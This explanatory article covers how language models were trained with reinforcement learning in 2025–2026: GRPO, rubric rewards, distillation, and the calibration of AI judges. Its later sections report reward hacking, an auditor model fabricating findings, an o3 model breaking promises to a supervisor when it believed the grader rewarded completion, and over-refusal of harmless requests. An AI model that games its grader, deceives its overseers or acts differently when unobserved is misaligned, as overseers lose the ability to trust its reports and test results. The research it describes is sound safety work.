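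Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If the policy had been right six times, the advantages would be 0.58 for a correct answer and −1.73 for a wrong one, because the rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value.

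If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for problems that the current model solves only some of the time. The formula doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so GRPO can use a software test, a reward model or an AI judge.

A program can check only part of what makes an answer good. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open model for coding and reasoning, describes this problem in training the model to follow precise instructions. A short program checked each constraint, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. When this was the only reward, the model met the constraint but avoided the user's actual request. The team had to add an AI judge and reward only answers that passed both checks.

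### Rubrics for open-ended work

With rubric rewards, a model grades answers against a written list of criteria. In 2025 and 2026, these rewards spread to tasks whose answers no program can check.

Reflection AI tested ways to turn such a list of criteria into a single reward. It bought prompts for writing, editing, planning, summarising and similar work, each with its own set of criteria, about 22 on average. It compared three rewards: the average of the criteria, an all-or-nothing reward that is 1 only if the answer meets every required criterion, and a combination of the two. The all-or-nothing reward produced the most answers that met every criterion. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but it notes that an earlier study, AdvancedIF, reached a similar conclusion.

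A strict reward, given only when an answer meets every criterion, can help when a model already meets most of them. Suppose a model meets each of 22 criteria 95% of the time, independently. Averaging the criteria gives a mean reward of 0.95, but only 32% of answers meet them all. Raising the rate for each criterion to 97% adds 0.02 to the average reward and raises the share of complete answers to 51%. The strict reward therefore leaves much more room for improvement when the average is near its maximum. It would be a poor choice for a weak model. At 80% per criterion, fewer than one answer in 100 would receive any reward, and most groups in GRPO would contain no successful answers.

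Reward models trained on human comparisons could score a confident error above an honest "I don't know", and Reflection AI used a newer kind of reward to correct this fault when it trained Beam to admit ignorance. It generated short factual questions from web documents and had a judge compare the model's answers with the known ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is *p*, which exceeds the reward for declining only when *p* is above 0.5.

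Beam declined to answer so rarely that reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reinforce. The team therefore first fine-tuned it on examples, two thirds of which showed the model declining to answer. The questions in those examples were ones an earlier version of Beam had failed to answer correctly, so that the model would learn the limits of its own knowledge. During reinforcement learning, confident errors fell while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same.

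Training also reduced a side effect of longer reasoning. Before training, when the model was allowed to reason for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it had declined after brief reasoning. Training lowered this to 12% by teaching the model when to answer, without teaching it new facts.

An earlier version of this reward had five levels, which gave extra credit for confident correct answers and penalized hedged errors less. The policy learned to exploit it because the judge inferred confidence from wording. A written standard is easier to inspect than a reward model trained on people's choices, but a model that applies it can still be exploited.

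AI judges also seem more reliable when they compare than when they score. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When each investigation was rewarded on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on a judge's comparison of two investigations worked better. Reflection AI also got better results from pairwise verdicts than from single scores, which clustered in about a quarter of the available range. Comparisons are still used to train these models, although people have largely stopped making them.

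### Recipes in late 2026

Reinforcement learning was a small addition to the bill for InstructGPT, and even for R1. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the chip-hours that three models spent on it with the chip-hours spent on pretraining:

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | more than 1.7 times |
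| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 4 times |

The last figure is partly an estimate. Chip-hours also overstate the amount of calculation in reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time, which uses them inefficiently. But the trend is clear. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk, Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

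Much of this training is on long tasks. Lambert shows figures from one day of training at Microsoft, where the median attempt at following an instruction took two minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. In 2017, a contractor could compare two video clips in a few seconds. Comparing two 93-minute work sessions would take far longer, and people would have to do it many thousands of times. Automatic checks cover some of these tasks, and Lambert says developers rely heavily on model graders for work that cannot be checked automatically.

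Many developers now train several specialist models and merge them. Lambert and Timbers trace the method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. Each specialist, or teacher, goes through SFT and reinforcement learning in its own field. A single student model then writes its own answers, and at each token training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. For one answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the loss is:

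loss = average over tokens *t* of KL( π(next token | x, y before t) ‖ π_teacher(next token | x, y before t) )

The student model gets detailed guidance at every token instead of one score for a whole answer. As with on-policy preference data, it also learns from situations its own answers lead to.

Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to conflicts between goals. When developers mix mathematics, coding and long tasks in one run, improving performance on one eventually worsens it on another. Training separate teachers avoids this during reinforcement learning and lets teams work in parallel. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers, and according to Lambert the latest GPT models use the method too. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead combined its specialists by fine-tuning on their written solutions.

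Beam had two teacher models. One learned coding, mathematics and other work with checkable results. The other, the "alignment teacher", learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness from automatic checks, rubrics and AI judges. Human comparisons influence only part of the alignment teacher's reward, whereas they supplied the whole reward in InstructGPT.

### What people still judge

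Human judgment still matters because Reflection AI treats it as the standard that its AI judges have to match. Every two weeks, people compared answers from the latest versions of Beam with answers from other models on 200 to 300 prompts. They also rated each answer on nine qualities, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Five people labelled each pair, and the team averaged the labels from the three who agreed most. It then adjusted its AI judges to fit the new labels. Because Reflection AI used the comparisons to calibrate judges, it needed far fewer than the more than one million that Meta collected to train Llama 2.

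The labels had to be fresh because people's priorities changed as the model improved. People cared most about coverage while answers were weak, then put more weight on focus once most answers covered the subject. A judge calibrated only on the early labels would have kept rewarding thoroughness after people began to find it tiresome.

In the first version of this training, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, which is a common failure. A stronger judge, better answers to compare against and a penalty on length fixed it. In the final check, the AI judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with the rival model GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

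Human labels also helped to correct problems caused by other rewards. Some of Beam's tasks required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, and after training on them it began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. The team added two AI graders to penalise this and similar habits, and set the size of each penalty by how often the problems that grader flagged matched those people flagged.

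It is uncertain how far other companies work this way. Reflection AI is unusually open, and its practice may not match that of the leading laboratories. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders do not know how many human comparisons go into current versions of ChatGPT or Claude, or whether those comparisons train the models directly or only calibrate judges.

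### Are the newer rewards safer?

Flattery cannot increase a verifiable reward, but the newer rewards have not ended the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

A more worrying possibility is that heavy reinforcement learning trains a model to aim for high marks instead of doing the task well. The two aims are hard to tell apart because they produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

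The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote different code, the difference showed whose preferences the model followed. The documents had to put the grader in conflict with someone else because a model that learns only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for that reason.

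On average across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the models' preference changed little, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

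| What the documents said | Earlier in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Late in training, then, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's post on the same work, reports a similar pattern in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Such a model could pass a safety test by recognising which behaviour is rewarded, and behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

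The method looks sound. The researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. In a model that others had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

The result's implications for the choice of reward are less clear, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare verifiable rewards with human comparisons, and a model trained by RLHF might come to track its reward model in the same way. They also tested versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. The effect may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its training on verifiable rewards and did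 not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too small to produce reward-seeking, or the effect could just as well come from something particular to o3.

### Why such traits spread

Reflection AI derived a simple rule for how GRPO changes the frequency of a behaviour. If *s* is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and *g* is how much better those answers score than the rest, measured in standard deviations within a group, then:

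rate of change of log( s / (1 − s) ) ≈ 2c × g × s(1 − s)

The constant *c* depends on the training set-up. A behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives becomes more common, one that earns less becomes less common, and one that makes no difference to the reward stays as common as it was after SFT. Rare behaviours spread slowly at first. At the same *g*, a behaviour in half of all answers spreads about 25 times as fast as one in 1% of them. Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run, then used a companion equation for the reward to predict the gains across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The team also used the rule to find and suppress minor bad habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

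Reward-seeking has an unusual advantage under such a rule because working out what the grader rewards may help with every kind of task, while a trick for passing one kind of software test earns reward only on that kind. The essay *Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model of this, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, training a model on a wider range of tasks, the usual remedy when it has learned the wrong lesson, could make reward seeking worse.

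Reinforcement learning can spread good traits as well. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic training scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including in fields outside the training data, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as rewarding that behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a test where the model itself faced a fictional dilemma, misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's current constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. In 2022, a judge model had applied a constitution's principles to pairs of answers, whereas here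 the assistant itself learned from text about such principles.

Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score too, but did not improve results in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have chosen the wrong method. The problem remains open even at Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey of the interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
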